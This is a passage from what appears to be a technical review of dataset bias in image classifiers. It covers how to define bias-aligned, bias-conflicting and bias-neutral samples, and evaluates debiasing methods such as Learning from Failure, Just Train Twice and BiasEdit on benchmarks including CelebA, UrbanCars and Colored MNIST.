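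$$\frac{\theta p}{1 - p + \theta p} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{p}{p + \theta(1-p)}.$$

In CelebA, 14.9% of the people are blond. The table shows what share of the images could be of women if both genders counted as biased.

| Threshold on the simplified score | Lowest share of women | Highest share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 25.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 63.7% |

The actual share is 58.1%, which is consistent with a threshold of 0.1 but not 0.5. Kuang and colleagues say that high prevalence implies matched proportions, but this is strictly true only as the threshold approaches 1.

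They also found that an attribute value's bias magnitude depends on how rare the value is, even when the proportions match. Suppose both attribute values have a simplified score of 0.9. If each occurs in half the images, each has a bias magnitude of 1.20 bits. If one occurs in only 1% of the images, its magnitude rises to 3.22 bits, and that of the common value falls to 0.02. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence drops from 100% to 1%. This may be common, since most objects are absent from most photographs. Kuang and colleagues attribute the low prevalence in COCO to the rarity of the biased value.

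### Ten digits and one biased colour

A variant of the coloured digits shows what the neutral category adds. There are again 90,000 images, 9,000 in each colour. Of the red images, 8,910 show a 0 and each other digit appears in ten. Each of the other nine colours has 900 images of every digit. The bias magnitude is 4.69 bits for red and 0.05 bits for each of the other colours. Only red exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 10%.

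| Category | Images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned (red 0) | 8,910 | 9.9% |
| Bias-conflicting (red 1 to 9) | 90 | 0.1% |
| Bias-neutral (any other colour) | 81,000 | 90.0% |

With only two categories, someone would have to class a green 7 as aligned or conflicting, even though green doesn't help predict the digit. The conflict ratio is also ambiguous, because conflicting images make up 0.1% of all images but 1% of those whose colour does help predict the digit.

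This dataset has 17,010 zeros but only 8,110 images of each of the other digits, whereas Kuang and colleagues keep the proportions of the digits fixed when they construct such data. If each digit has 9,000 images, only 90 zeros remain for the nine other colours, ten for each. Green is then strong evidence that the digit is *not* 0, and its magnitude rises to 0.51 bits. All ten colours now exceed the threshold, so the prevalence is 100% instead of 10%.

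But green still favours none of the other nine digits, so $g(\text{green})$ has no obvious value. Kuang and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by specifying beforehand which colours are biased. Applying their threshold to the finished dataset would give a different answer. Neither the two categories nor the three allow for an attribute value that is informative about the label without suggesting a particular one.

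### Two bias attributes in one image

An image can also be aligned on one attribute and conflicting on another. *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) therefore gives each image two letters, one per bias attribute, with A for aligned and C for conflicting. Its first example uses CelebA, with smiling as the target and gender and age as the bias attributes. Young women are AA, old women AC, young men CA and old men CC. These groups don't specify whether the person is smiling, so the letters presumably apply to smiling faces and reverse for the others. The paper classes AC, CA and CC all as bias-conflicting, though the error rate was higher when both attributes conflicted than when only one did.

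Their other example is UrbanCars, a dataset that *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced to study two shortcuts at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car pasted onto the centre of a background, with another object to its right. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country ones include forest and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country ones include cows and horses.

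In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images. The two matches are independent within each type of car, so both occur in $0.95^2 = 90.25\%$ of images. The test set contains every combination in equal proportions. The table shows the accuracies of a ResNet-50 after standard training. Each is the average of 97.6% minus the drop that Li and colleagues report, except the figure for AA, which is calculated from the average.

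| Background, object | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, aligned (AA) | 90.25% | 99.2% |
| Aligned, conflicting (AC) | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Conflicting, aligned (CA) | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Conflicting, conflicting (CC) | 0.25% | 28.4% |

One conflict lowers accuracy by 11 or 15 percentage points, but both together (CC) lower it by 69, far more than the sum of the two. A plausible explanation is that the car and one matching clue can usually outweigh one misleading clue, whereas the car alone cannot outweigh two. Grouping the last three rows as "conflicting" hides this drop because CC makes up less than 3% of the group. The group's average accuracy, weighted by training shares, is 83%.

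### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

The single category also causes problems for debiasing. Li and colleagues tested several training methods with labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows two of these methods. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group, and subsampling discards images until the groups are equal in size. The accuracies again come from subtracting the published drops.

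| Training | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling, object labels | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

With labels for only one attribute, group DRO made the network less dependent on that attribute and more dependent on the other. Object labels divide the cars into four groups by car type and object, but 95% of the cars in each group still have the matching background. The network can therefore reduce its loss in every group by relying on the background, which may explain the shift. All four label-based methods that Li and colleagues tested showed the same shift, whichever attribute they had labels for.

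Accuracy on images with two conflicts improved in all of these cases, though sometimes only slightly. Subsampling with object labels raised it by about two percentage points, while accuracy on images with only a conflicting background fell by nearly 50 points. A researcher who looked only at images with two conflicts would have counted this as progress, so Li and colleagues report the three kinds of conflict separately instead of using worst-group accuracy alone.

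Their experiments are good evidence that debiasing for one attribute can increase reliance on another, at least when both are strongly correlated with the label, but not that it always does. With both sets of labels, group DRO greatly improved accuracy on the CC images, though its average accuracy under the training proportions fell to 91.6%. Li and colleagues' method, which trains separate final layers on images with altered backgrounds or objects, reduced all three drops to below six points. It does not need attribute labels for each image, but someone must know which shortcuts to alter.

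### Attributes that vary by degree

Some attributes, such as the amount of tissue in an image, have no natural categories. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) divided large microscope images into patches and trained a network to detect tumours. A patch counts as positive if it contains at least one tumour pixel. Positive patches tend to contain a lot of tissue, while negative ones are mostly empty background, so the amount of tissue predicts the label.

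To form groups, Asaad and colleagues had to divide patches into "small tissue" and "large tissue", and they tried cut-offs of 10% and 3% of the patch area. A patch with 5% tissue is "small" under the first cut-off and "large" under the second. If it contains a tumour, it is bias-conflicting at 10% and bias-aligned at 3%. A patch without a tumour switches the other way. Every patch between the two cut-offs therefore changes category, although the image and its label stay the same.

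| Training method and criterion for choosing the model | Worst group, 10% cut-off | Worst group, 3% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, average accuracy over the classes | 63.75% | 48.94% |
| Standard, worst-group accuracy | 73.54% | 69.46% |
| GERNE, worst-group accuracy | 80.93% | 76.40% |

The choice of model in the first row does not depend on the cut-off. The average accuracy over the two classes was about 93.5% in both cases, but the worst-group accuracy differed by 15 points. With the lower cut-off, the tumour patches in the "small" group contain even less tissue and are presumably harder to classify.

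GERNE, the debiasing method in the last row, compares the training gradients of a more biased and a less biased batch of images, then pushes the update further in the less biased direction. It scores about seven points higher than standard training with the same selection criterion, and this gain hardly depends on the cut-off, so the comparison between methods is more robust than the absolute scores.

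It is less clear how much of the difficulty is due to a shortcut. A tumour is tissue, so a patch with 3% tissue can be at most 3% tumour. A network might miss such a tumour because it associates little tissue with a negative label, or because there is little tumour to see. Asaad and colleagues also plotted correct and incorrect predictions against the amount of tissue in negative patches and the amount of tumour in positive ones. Errors were relatively common in negative patches with a lot of tissue and positive patches with little tumour. These plots need no cut-off, but they do not separate the two explanations.

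### Clues to a single class

The usual benchmarks have one bias attribute with a value for every class, but in ImageNet a clue may matter for only one of the thousand classes. Li and colleagues found that many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters that names a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton images in the validation set has such a watermark, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

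Li and colleagues tested whether the watermark mattered by adding a similar one to every validation image. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Together, these changes are strong evidence that the network used the watermark to identify cartons. The pretrained model CLIP was less sensitive to the watermark, but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned the association from similar carton images in its training data.

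A carton with a watermark is bias-aligned, and a goldfish with a watermark is bias-conflicting. A goldfish without a watermark is bias-neutral, because the absence of a watermark is not associated with any particular class. Definitions differ on a carton without a watermark. Under Kuang and colleagues' definitions, it is neutral for the same reason. But Hu and colleagues describe bias-conflicting images as those without the biased feature, which would make it conflicting.

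The name matters because the network does badly on such cartons. If they are neutral, a shortcut can harm neutral images, because the network has learned to rely on a clue that they lack. The harm can be large even when the clue's prevalence is low. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar in size, so if only cartons have the watermark, its prevalence is at most about one in a thousand images, but it makes a large difference to how well the network recognizes an entire class.

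Li and colleagues also looked for trade-offs between shortcuts on ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker than on UrbanCars. For example, training on restyled images made a network less dependent on texture, but its gain on watermarked cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. The validation set has only 50 images of each class, so a six-point difference is three images.

Other clues in ImageNet involve objects that often appear together. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites Singla and Feizi's example of butterflies, which often appear with flowers. The paper itself studies models that answer questions about images, a task with no fixed set of labels and so no joint table. Yang, Lee and colleagues looked for misleading clues among GPT-4o's wrong answers, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. They used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to narrow 11,225 errors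 to 194. Next, they generated images with and without each clue, and kept the 124 cases in which the clue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. This approach identifies conflicting images by a clue's effect on a model, without counting how often the clue occurs in training.

Some classes have no conflicting images. If "man" is the only biased value in CelebA, the only conflicting images are those of blond men, so the non-blond class has none. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) made training sets of breast MRI scans with no conflicting images in any class. In one, all the images with tumours came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all those without tumours came from 3-tesla scanners. A ResNet-50 reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern and 52% on test images without it.

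Another of their training sets paired tumours with Caucasian patients and tumour-free images with Asian patients, so a test image of an Asian patient with a tumour is conflicting. An image from an African American patient is neither aligned nor conflicting, because the training set contains no African American patients.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Because biases differ so much in kind, a method that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that *Change is Hard* reported for its training methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and were negatively correlated with those on NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only the last layer of a network, was the second worst on NICO++.

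Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Standard training should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To decide which problems are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{standard}})}$$

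Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the images and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{standard}}$ is a network trained in the standard way, and $M_{\text{reweighted}}$ is the same kind of network trained with more weight on small groups. A high $K$ means reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable.

$K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. CelebA has the highest value of all the benchmarks tested, although gender and hair colour share only 0.08 bits of mutual information, compared with 0.54 bits for background and bird type. Bell and colleagues argue that mutual information is inadequate because it doesn't account for how hard the attribute and the target are to learn. The negative value for NICO++ means that reweighting worsened the fit to its worst group. Low accuracy in that group is probably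 caused mainly by something other than a spurious correlation, so it is risky to assume that the worst group in a dataset is bias-conflicting.

ImageNetBG, a benchmark that tests the effect of image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. After standard training, accuracy on it was nearly the same for every group, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds, despite its good scores. An outside annotator chose between two values for its gender attribute, which they say could reinforce harmful views about people who do not fit either. Such people also make it harder to sort the images, because a portrait needs a definite attribute value before anyone can call it aligned or conflicting.

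For a new dataset, they recommend finding the benchmark with the closest $K$ and using the method that does best on it. On five of eight test datasets, including one tie, this gave the highest accuracy when compared with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. The evidence for this recommendation is modest, and much weaker than the evidence that benchmarks disagree. Two of the wins were by no more than 0.2 percentage points, and on MetaShift the recommended method was almost eight points worse than the best alternative.

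### Separate labels for each attribute and value

The two categories may still work if researchers apply them to one attribute value at a time, as *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues) does. It calls an attribute value spurious if it is easier to learn than the label and if a large share of the images that have it, typically at least 70%, have the same label. An image is conflicting if it has a spurious value but not the label that usually goes with it. Values that are not spurious need no category, and a class can have several conflicting groups or none.

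This solves the problem of the green 7, but the 70% threshold does not account for how common each label is. Yenamandra and colleagues count only blond men as conflicting in CelebA. But 76% of the women are not blond, so "woman" also passes the threshold as a clue to "not blond", and blond women should count as conflicting too. With ten equally common digits, a colour that raised the probability of one digit from 10% to 60% would not pass. Kuang and colleagues' magnitude avoids both problems.

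Yenamandra and colleagues also assume that each image has at most one spurious attribute, which is untrue of UrbanCars. Without that assumption, an image needs a separate category for every bias attribute, as in Hu and colleagues' two-letter codes. To measure accuracy for every combination, a researcher must multiply the number of labels by the number of values of each attribute:

$$\text{number of groups} = |\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}_1| \times |\mathcal{A}_2| \times \dots \times |\mathcal{A}_k|$$

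This gives four groups for Waterbirds and eight for UrbanCars. Yenamandra and colleagues' version of NICO++ has six classes and six contexts, which makes 36 groups, 30 of them conflicting. In their most biased training set, those 30 groups contain about 5% of the 7,839 images, an average of 13 each. In CelebA, hair colour and the other 39 attributes would make $2^{40}$ groups, or about 1.1 trillion, for 162,770 images. Even eleven more yes-or-no attributes would divide the 1,387 blond men into 2,048 groups, so hundreds of these would be empty.

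Another option is to make a separate table of hair colour against each of the 39 attributes, which requires only 156 groups. But on UrbanCars, separate tables would have missed the worst result, the 28% that standard training scored on images where both the background and the object conflict. In a balanced test set, half the images with a conflicting background also have a conflicting object, so standard training would score about 55% on images with a conflicting background and 57% on images with a conflicting object. Checking every pair of the 39 attributes would catch such cases, but it would require 741 tables with eight groups each and could still miss a failure that occurs only when three attributes conflict.

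## Can the two kinds of sample be told apart without attribute labels?

Sorting images into groups or computing a worst-group accuracy requires a bias-attribute label for every image. These labels are expensive to collect, and nobody can collect them for an attribute that nobody has noticed. Many debiasing methods therefore try to infer which images are bias-conflicting using only the images and their class labels. Most rely on the loss curves that Nam and colleagues observed under a malignant bias. If a network fits the bias-aligned images first, the images it still gets wrong early in training should be mostly bias-conflicting.

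### The Learning from Failure algorithm

Nam and colleagues built a training method on this observation and named it Learning from Failure. It trains two networks at the same time. The biased network, $f_B$, should rely on the bias attribute as heavily as possible. The debiased network, $f_D$, should learn the target attribute, and it is the classifier that the researcher keeps. Each training step has four parts:

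1. Draw a small batch of training images at random.
2. Update $f_B$ with a loss that favours images it already classifies well.
3. Give each image a weight, based on how its loss under $f_B$ compares with its loss under $f_D$.
4. Update $f_D$ with the ordinary cross-entropy loss multiplied by these weights.

The loss in the second part is the generalised cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

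where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula turns into the usual cross-entropy $-\ln p_y$. Its gradient is the gradient of the cross-entropy multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, so images with a high $p_y$ count for more than they otherwise would. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models*, give 0.7 as the value of $q$ in Learning from Failure.

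Suppose $f_B$ has begun to associate colours with digits, and assigns the class 0 a probability of 0.90 for a red 0 but 0.01 for a green 0. If $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the correct digit, the gradient of an image's loss with respect to that digit's logit has magnitude $1 - p_y$ under cross-entropy and $p_y^{\,q}(1 - p_y)$ under generalised cross-entropy.

| Image | Probability of the correct digit | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, generalised cross-entropy |
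|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
| Green 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 |

The green 0 produces a gradient ten times as large as the red 0's under cross-entropy, which is how a standard network eventually corrects its mistakes. With the generalised loss, the red 0's gradient is more than twice as large as the green 0's, so $f_B$ continues to rely more on colour as it trains.

The weight in the third part is the relative difficulty of the image,

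$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. It is close to 1 if only the biased network struggles with the image, close to 0 if only the debiased network does, and 0.5 if both have the same loss. The probabilities in the next table are again invented for illustration.

| Image | Probability and loss, $f_B$ | Probability and loss, $f_D$ | Weight |
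|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0.99, loss 0.01 | 0.80, loss 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Green 0 | 0.01, loss 4.61 | 0.30, loss 1.20 | 0.79 |

The green 0 has about 18 times the weight of the red 0. A training set with 99.5% aligned images has 199 aligned images for every conflicting one. If every aligned image had the red 0's weight in the table and every conflicting image had the green 0's, the conflicting images would make up 8.5% of the total weight instead of 0.5%.

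### What the method gained on Colored MNIST

With 99.5% of the training images aligned, Learning from Failure, which uses no attribute labels, raised accuracy on the unbiased evaluation set from 35.34% to 63.39%. On the conflicting images alone, accuracy rose from 28.15% to 63.49%. Group DRO, which Nam and colleagues supplied with colour labels, reached 59.67% on the unbiased set. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the same conflict ratio, Learning from Failure produced a smaller gain, from 17.93% to 31.66%.

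The debiased network's accuracy on aligned images, which Nam and colleagues do not discuss, can also be calculated from the two Colored MNIST scores. It is about 62%, compared with roughly 100% for standard training. On new images with the training set's mix of aligned and conflicting samples, the standard network would therefore score 99.6% and the debiased one about 62.5%. A network trained on unbiased data reached 96.41%, so the debiased network has not learned shape well, although it has largely stopped using colour. It probably learned shape poorly because its training depended heavily on 300 conflicting images out of 60,000.

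The method also relies on an assumption from outside the data, even though it uses no attribute labels. It assumes that the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target, which Nam and colleagues describe as a generic and easily obtained form of human knowledge. When colour is the target and the digit is the bias attribute, that assumption is false, and the errors of $f_B$ no longer identify the conflicting images.

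### Just Train Twice and the contaminated biased network

*Just Train Twice* uses the same idea in a simpler form. The first stage trains an ordinary network for a limited number of steps, and the training images it misclassifies form an error set. The second stage trains a new network on all the training images, with those in the error set repeated several times. Unlike Learning from Failure, the method selects images only once and does not deliberately bias the first network. Across two image datasets and two text datasets, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points and closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

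If the first stage runs for too many steps, the network can fit the whole training set, which leaves the error set empty. Learning from Failure has a related weakness. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee and colleagues compared its biased network with one trained with explicit bias labels. They used a version of Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, a set of face photographs with age as the target and gender as the bias attribute, both with a conflict ratio of 1%. The original biased network did better on the unbiased test set, which is a fault here because it means the network had learned something about the target. This brought the weights of aligned and conflicting images closer together and made the debiased network less accurate.

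Even 1% of conflicting images therefore interferes with learning the bias. Lee and colleagues' remedy, BiasEnsemble, removes suspected conflicting images from the training set of $f_B$, while the debiased network still trains on all images. The method first trains several networks briefly from different random starting points. Each network flags an image if it assigns the correct label a probability below some threshold, and the method removes the images that a majority of the networks flag.

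Several networks are useful because an attribute such as gender consists of many visible cues. Lee and colleagues found that one biased network relied mainly on the lips and another on the hair. One network might therefore classify a man with long hair as bias-aligned and the other as bias-conflicting, so the results from a single detector varied a lot between runs.

### Errors with other causes

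Hu and colleagues found the same contamination in both kinds of biased network, the ordinary one and the one trained with generalised cross-entropy. They trained each for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) on CelebA and UrbanCars. Error rates fell in every group, including those that conflict on both bias attributes. By the end, the ordinary network's error rate on CelebA's conflicting images was close to zero.

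Stopping early does not fully solve the problem. After one or two epochs, the network has not finished learning the bias either, so it still misclassifies some aligned images, and there are far more of those. Suppose that the biased network gets 90% of the conflicting images wrong and only 2% of the aligned ones. In the table of 90,000 digits, that makes 810 conflicting images and 1,782 aligned ones. In general, the conflicting share of the error set is

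$$\frac{\rho\, e_{\text{conflicting}}}{\rho\, e_{\text{conflicting}} + (1-\rho)\, e_{\text{aligned}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the conflict ratio and $e$ the error rate in each category. Here it is 31%. With a conflict ratio of 1%, an error rate of just 0.9% on the aligned images is enough to make half the error set aligned.

An error set of this quality is a poor guide to whether an individual image is aligned or conflicting, but it can still improve training. If each of the 2,592 images in the set appeared 50 times in the second network's training data, conflicting images would make up 19% of that data instead of 1%. This may be why *Just Train Twice* works despite its crude selection.

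Hu and colleagues' method, Echoes, trains a biased network and lowers the weight of every misclassified image after each epoch. An image that the network repeatedly gets wrong soon has almost no influence, so the network can keep learning the bias without fitting the exceptions. The target network uses the inverse of these weights. Echoes leaves the weights in a class unchanged if the class's error rate is above a threshold, to avoid discarding images from a class that the network has not yet learned. Hu and colleagues justify the loss of data with an experiment in which a network trained on 20% of the UrbanCars images classified 85.2% of the aligned test images correctly, compared with 92.4% for a network trained on the full set.

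Mislabelled images are harder to exclude. As Nam and colleagues note, networks also tend to fit wrong labels late, so a high early loss can indicate either a conflicting image or a wrong label. In the table of digits, a red 0 wrongly labelled 7 falls in the same cell as a correctly labelled red 7, so even knowing the colour of every image would not separate them. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, about half of the images off the diagonal would be there because of a wrong label.

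The relative-difficulty weight partly protects against this. The debiased network also has a high loss on a red 0 labelled 7, because the image looks like a 0 in both colour and shape. If the two networks' losses are equal, the weight is 0.5, which is below the 0.79 for the green 0 in the example but still about twelve times the weight of an ordinary red 0. If $f_D$ then memorises the wrong label, its loss falls and the weight rises further.

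Unusual or blurred images can have high losses for similar reasons. Ko and colleagues assume that the 100 training images with the highest loss are conflicting, and they generate new images from the captions of these 100. One of their datasets is a version of Nam and colleagues' action dataset with a conflict ratio of 1%. If it is about as large as the original, which has 1,941 training images, it contains about 19 conflicting images, so about 80 of the 100 selected images must be aligned.

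Errors can also help identify the attribute rather than the individual images. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* breaks a trained network's internal activity into a small number of visual concepts. It calculates how this activity would have to change to correct each error on a held-out set. A concept is suspect if the correction tends to add it when the network has missed a class and to remove it when the network has wrongly predicted that class. On Waterbirds, the suspect concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for the other pairs of concept and bias label. On CelebA, their average correlation with gender was only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other pairs.

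Suppressing the suspect concepts nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by up to 10.4 percentage points, so the method found concepts that affected the network's decisions. But the network's errors did not reveal the annotated attribute. A method that infers categories from a network's mistakes will recover the patterns behind those mistakes, which can differ from the annotated groups.

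### Training sets with little or no bias

Learning from Failure emphasises some training images even when the training set is unbiased. Kuang and colleagues applied it to a Colored MNIST with no bias and obtained an accuracy of 70.19%, compared with 94.14% for standard training. On an unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, the figures were 52.04% and 67.91%. Using the method without knowing whether a dataset is biased is therefore a considerable risk.

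Kuang and colleagues trace the failure to bias-neutral images. When most images are neutral, the biased network learns the target attribute from them, because nothing else predicts their labels. Its loss on them is then low, so they get little weight in the debiased network's training. But neutral images are the best source of information about the target, because no bias attribute interferes. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights on a version of Colored MNIST in which only some colours were biased, and found that the neutral images did receive little weight.

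Their remedy is to corrupt the target attribute in the images given to the biased network. For photographs and digits, they cut each image into patches and shuffle them, which destroys shape but preserves colour. This raised the accuracy of Learning from Failure on the unbiased digits to 93.18%. On the unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy reached only 57.29%, still more than ten points below standard training. The remedy also requires knowing that the target is defined by shape, which is a modest requirement, but the images and labels do not contain that information.

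The method can also perform worse than others when the data are biased, not just in the extreme case of unbiased data. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared nine training methods at several conflict ratios. The table gives accuracies on unbiased test sets for two of the methods.

| Dataset | Conflict ratio | Standard training | Learning from Failure |
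|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 34.61% | 62.01% |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 92.77% | 90.76% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 73.46% | 73.07% |
| BFFHQ | 20% | 95.47% | 83.59% |
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 64.18% | 59.80% |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 79.23% | 72.94% |

On BFFHQ and Waterbirds, Learning from Failure did worse than standard training at all five conflict ratios tested. BiasEnsemble raised Learning from Failure's score to 66.71% on Colored MNIST at a 0.5% conflict ratio, but lowered it to 69.61% on BFFHQ. Two groups of researchers independently found the large gain on Colored MNIST, so it is real, but it poorly predicts results on photographs.

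### When no image breaks the pattern

All these methods need at least a few conflicting images. Without them, the colour rule and the shape rule both classify every training image correctly, so no image has a high loss under one rule and a low loss under the other.

No algorithm could solve this problem from the same data. For example, two people might have the same fully aligned set of coloured digits, but one wants to recognise the digits and the other wants to recognise the colours, numbered with red as 0, green as 1 and so on. Their images and labels are identical, so an algorithm that uses nothing else will treat both tasks the same way. But the first person wants a green 0 classified as 0, and the second wants it classified as 1. Any classifier's accuracies on the two tasks, measured on the conflicting images, therefore add up to at most 100%. An algorithm that favours simple rules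 suits the second person, and one that favours complex rules may suit the first, but the training data give no reason to prefer either.

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) study a related problem. The data come from a mixture of environments, as in invariant risk minimisation, but there is no record of which environment each example came from. They prove that learning the invariant features is then impossible in general without further assumptions or information.

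This can happen even when conflicting images exist. Suppose there are two equally common labels and two environments of equal size. Shape matches the label in 80% of the images in both environments, while colour matches it in 90% of the images in one and 70% in the other. Among images with the same label in the same environment, whether shape matches is independent of whether colour matches. In the pooled data, both attributes match the label in 64% of the images, only shape in 16%, only colour in 16% and neither in 4%. Swapping the roles of shape and colour makes colour the stable attribute but leaves these percentages unchanged, so no amount of pooled data can reveal which attribute is stable.

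The result is consistent with the success of Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST, because the method makes the kind of assumption that Lin and colleagues say is necessary. They ask researchers to state such assumptions more explicitly. They also propose a method that uses auxiliary information to infer the environments, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for it to identify the invariant features.

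### Outside knowledge for fully aligned data

In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on datasets with no conflicting images. Their method makes such images using two pretrained models, rather than searching for them. First, a vision-language model, which describes images in words, lists keywords for every training image. For each class, the method keeps the keywords that make the class more probable than its base rate, then selects the one with the most mutual information with the class.

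Each condition excludes a different kind of bad candidate. Without the mutual information condition, the method picked rare words, such as "snacks" for young people and "brazil" for old people in BFFHQ. Without the comparison with the base rate, it picked "man" for both age groups, because a strong negative association also produces high mutual information. With both conditions, it picked "woman" for the young and "man" for the old, which is the bias built into the dataset.

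An image editor that follows written instructions then changes either the bias attribute or the target. It might turn a young woman into a young man or an old woman and keep the rest of the photograph the same. Seo and colleagues add the edited images to the originals and train a classifier in the standard way. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on conflicting test images after training on fully aligned data.

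| Dataset | Standard training | Learning from Failure | BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.56% | 1.13% | 91.28% |
| BFFHQ | 37.96% | 39.52% | 62.46% |
| Dogs & Cats (bias attribute: fur colour) | 20.03% | 30.35% | 59.04% |
| Waterbirds | 21.74% | 39.91% | 58.28% |

The digits show most clearly where the extra information comes from. The vision-language model and the editor both learned from images in which colour and digit varied independently, so the model has separate words for the two and the editor can change one without the other. The method also uses the meaning of the label, because it excludes keywords that name the class. In the example of the two people with identical data, one would call the class "zero" and the other "red", which is enough to tell their requests apart.

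The results on photographs are much weaker than those on digits. One possible difficulty is that the statistical conditions do not distinguish a bias attribute from a genuine sign of the class. In a set of old and young faces, "wrinkles" could satisfy both conditions as easily as "woman". Removing the class name can leave other words that describe looking old, so the method depends on the bias attribute having the strongest association of any keyword.

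The edited images matter more than the larger amount of data. When Seo and colleagues reduced the enlarged Colored MNIST to its original size, the average of the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples fell only from 93.95% to 92.70%. When they generated new images from captions instead of editing existing ones, the average was 69.05%.

### Pairs of similar images

Pretrained networks can also supply information without any text. The preprint *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* looks for pairs of images from different classes that a frozen CLIP model represents as very similar. In UrbanCars, each class has its own typical kind of background. If an urban car and a country car have the same kind of background, one of them must be bias-aligned on background and the other bias-conflicting.

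The UrbanCars training set contains 16 million pairs with one car of each type. In 18.1% of them, the two images share at least one shortcut, either the background or the additional object, and in 0.9% they share both. Among the 986 pairs whose similarity in CLIP's representation exceeded the chosen threshold, 94.8% shared at least one shortcut and 47.6% shared both. The attribute labels served only to check the selection, so this is strong evidence that CLIP similarity can reveal shared shortcuts on this dataset.

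Selecting a pair does not identify which of its two images is the conflicting one, and 986 pairs can include at most 1,972 images. The debiasing method does not require this information. It learns a linear transformation of CLIP's representation that pushes the two images in each selected pair apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together. With a linear classifier on the transformed representation, accuracy on the worst group in which both attributes conflict rose from 38.71% to 81.18%.

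In the same preprint, knowing the true attributes was not enough to correct the bias. PRISM, an existing method, uses a language model to generate possible bias attributes, then removes the corresponding directions from CLIP's representation. With a linear classifier, it scored 3.23% on the measure just described. Given descriptions of the two true attributes, it scored 17.74%, far below the 38.71% of the classifier without correction. The preprint suggests this is because the text directions for background and object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other behind.

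This failure may be specific to PRISM and to datasets with two shortcuts. When the experimenters classified images by their similarity to text descriptions instead of training a linear classifier, the true attributes raised PRISM's score from 1.61% to 30.65%. Uncorrected CLIP scored 0%. On BFFHQ, which has a single bias attribute, PRISM with a linear classifier beat the uncorrected version at every conflict ratio. The UrbanCars result is still a warning that identifying a bias and removing it are separate problems.

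### Choosing a model with labelled validation data

Many methods that train without attribute labels still use them to choose settings, such as the length of training and the weight of the error set. Researchers usually choose these settings by comparing results on a validation set. *Just Train Twice* chooses them by worst-group error, which requires a group label for every validation image. It concludes from its experiments that these labels are essential for its method and related ones.

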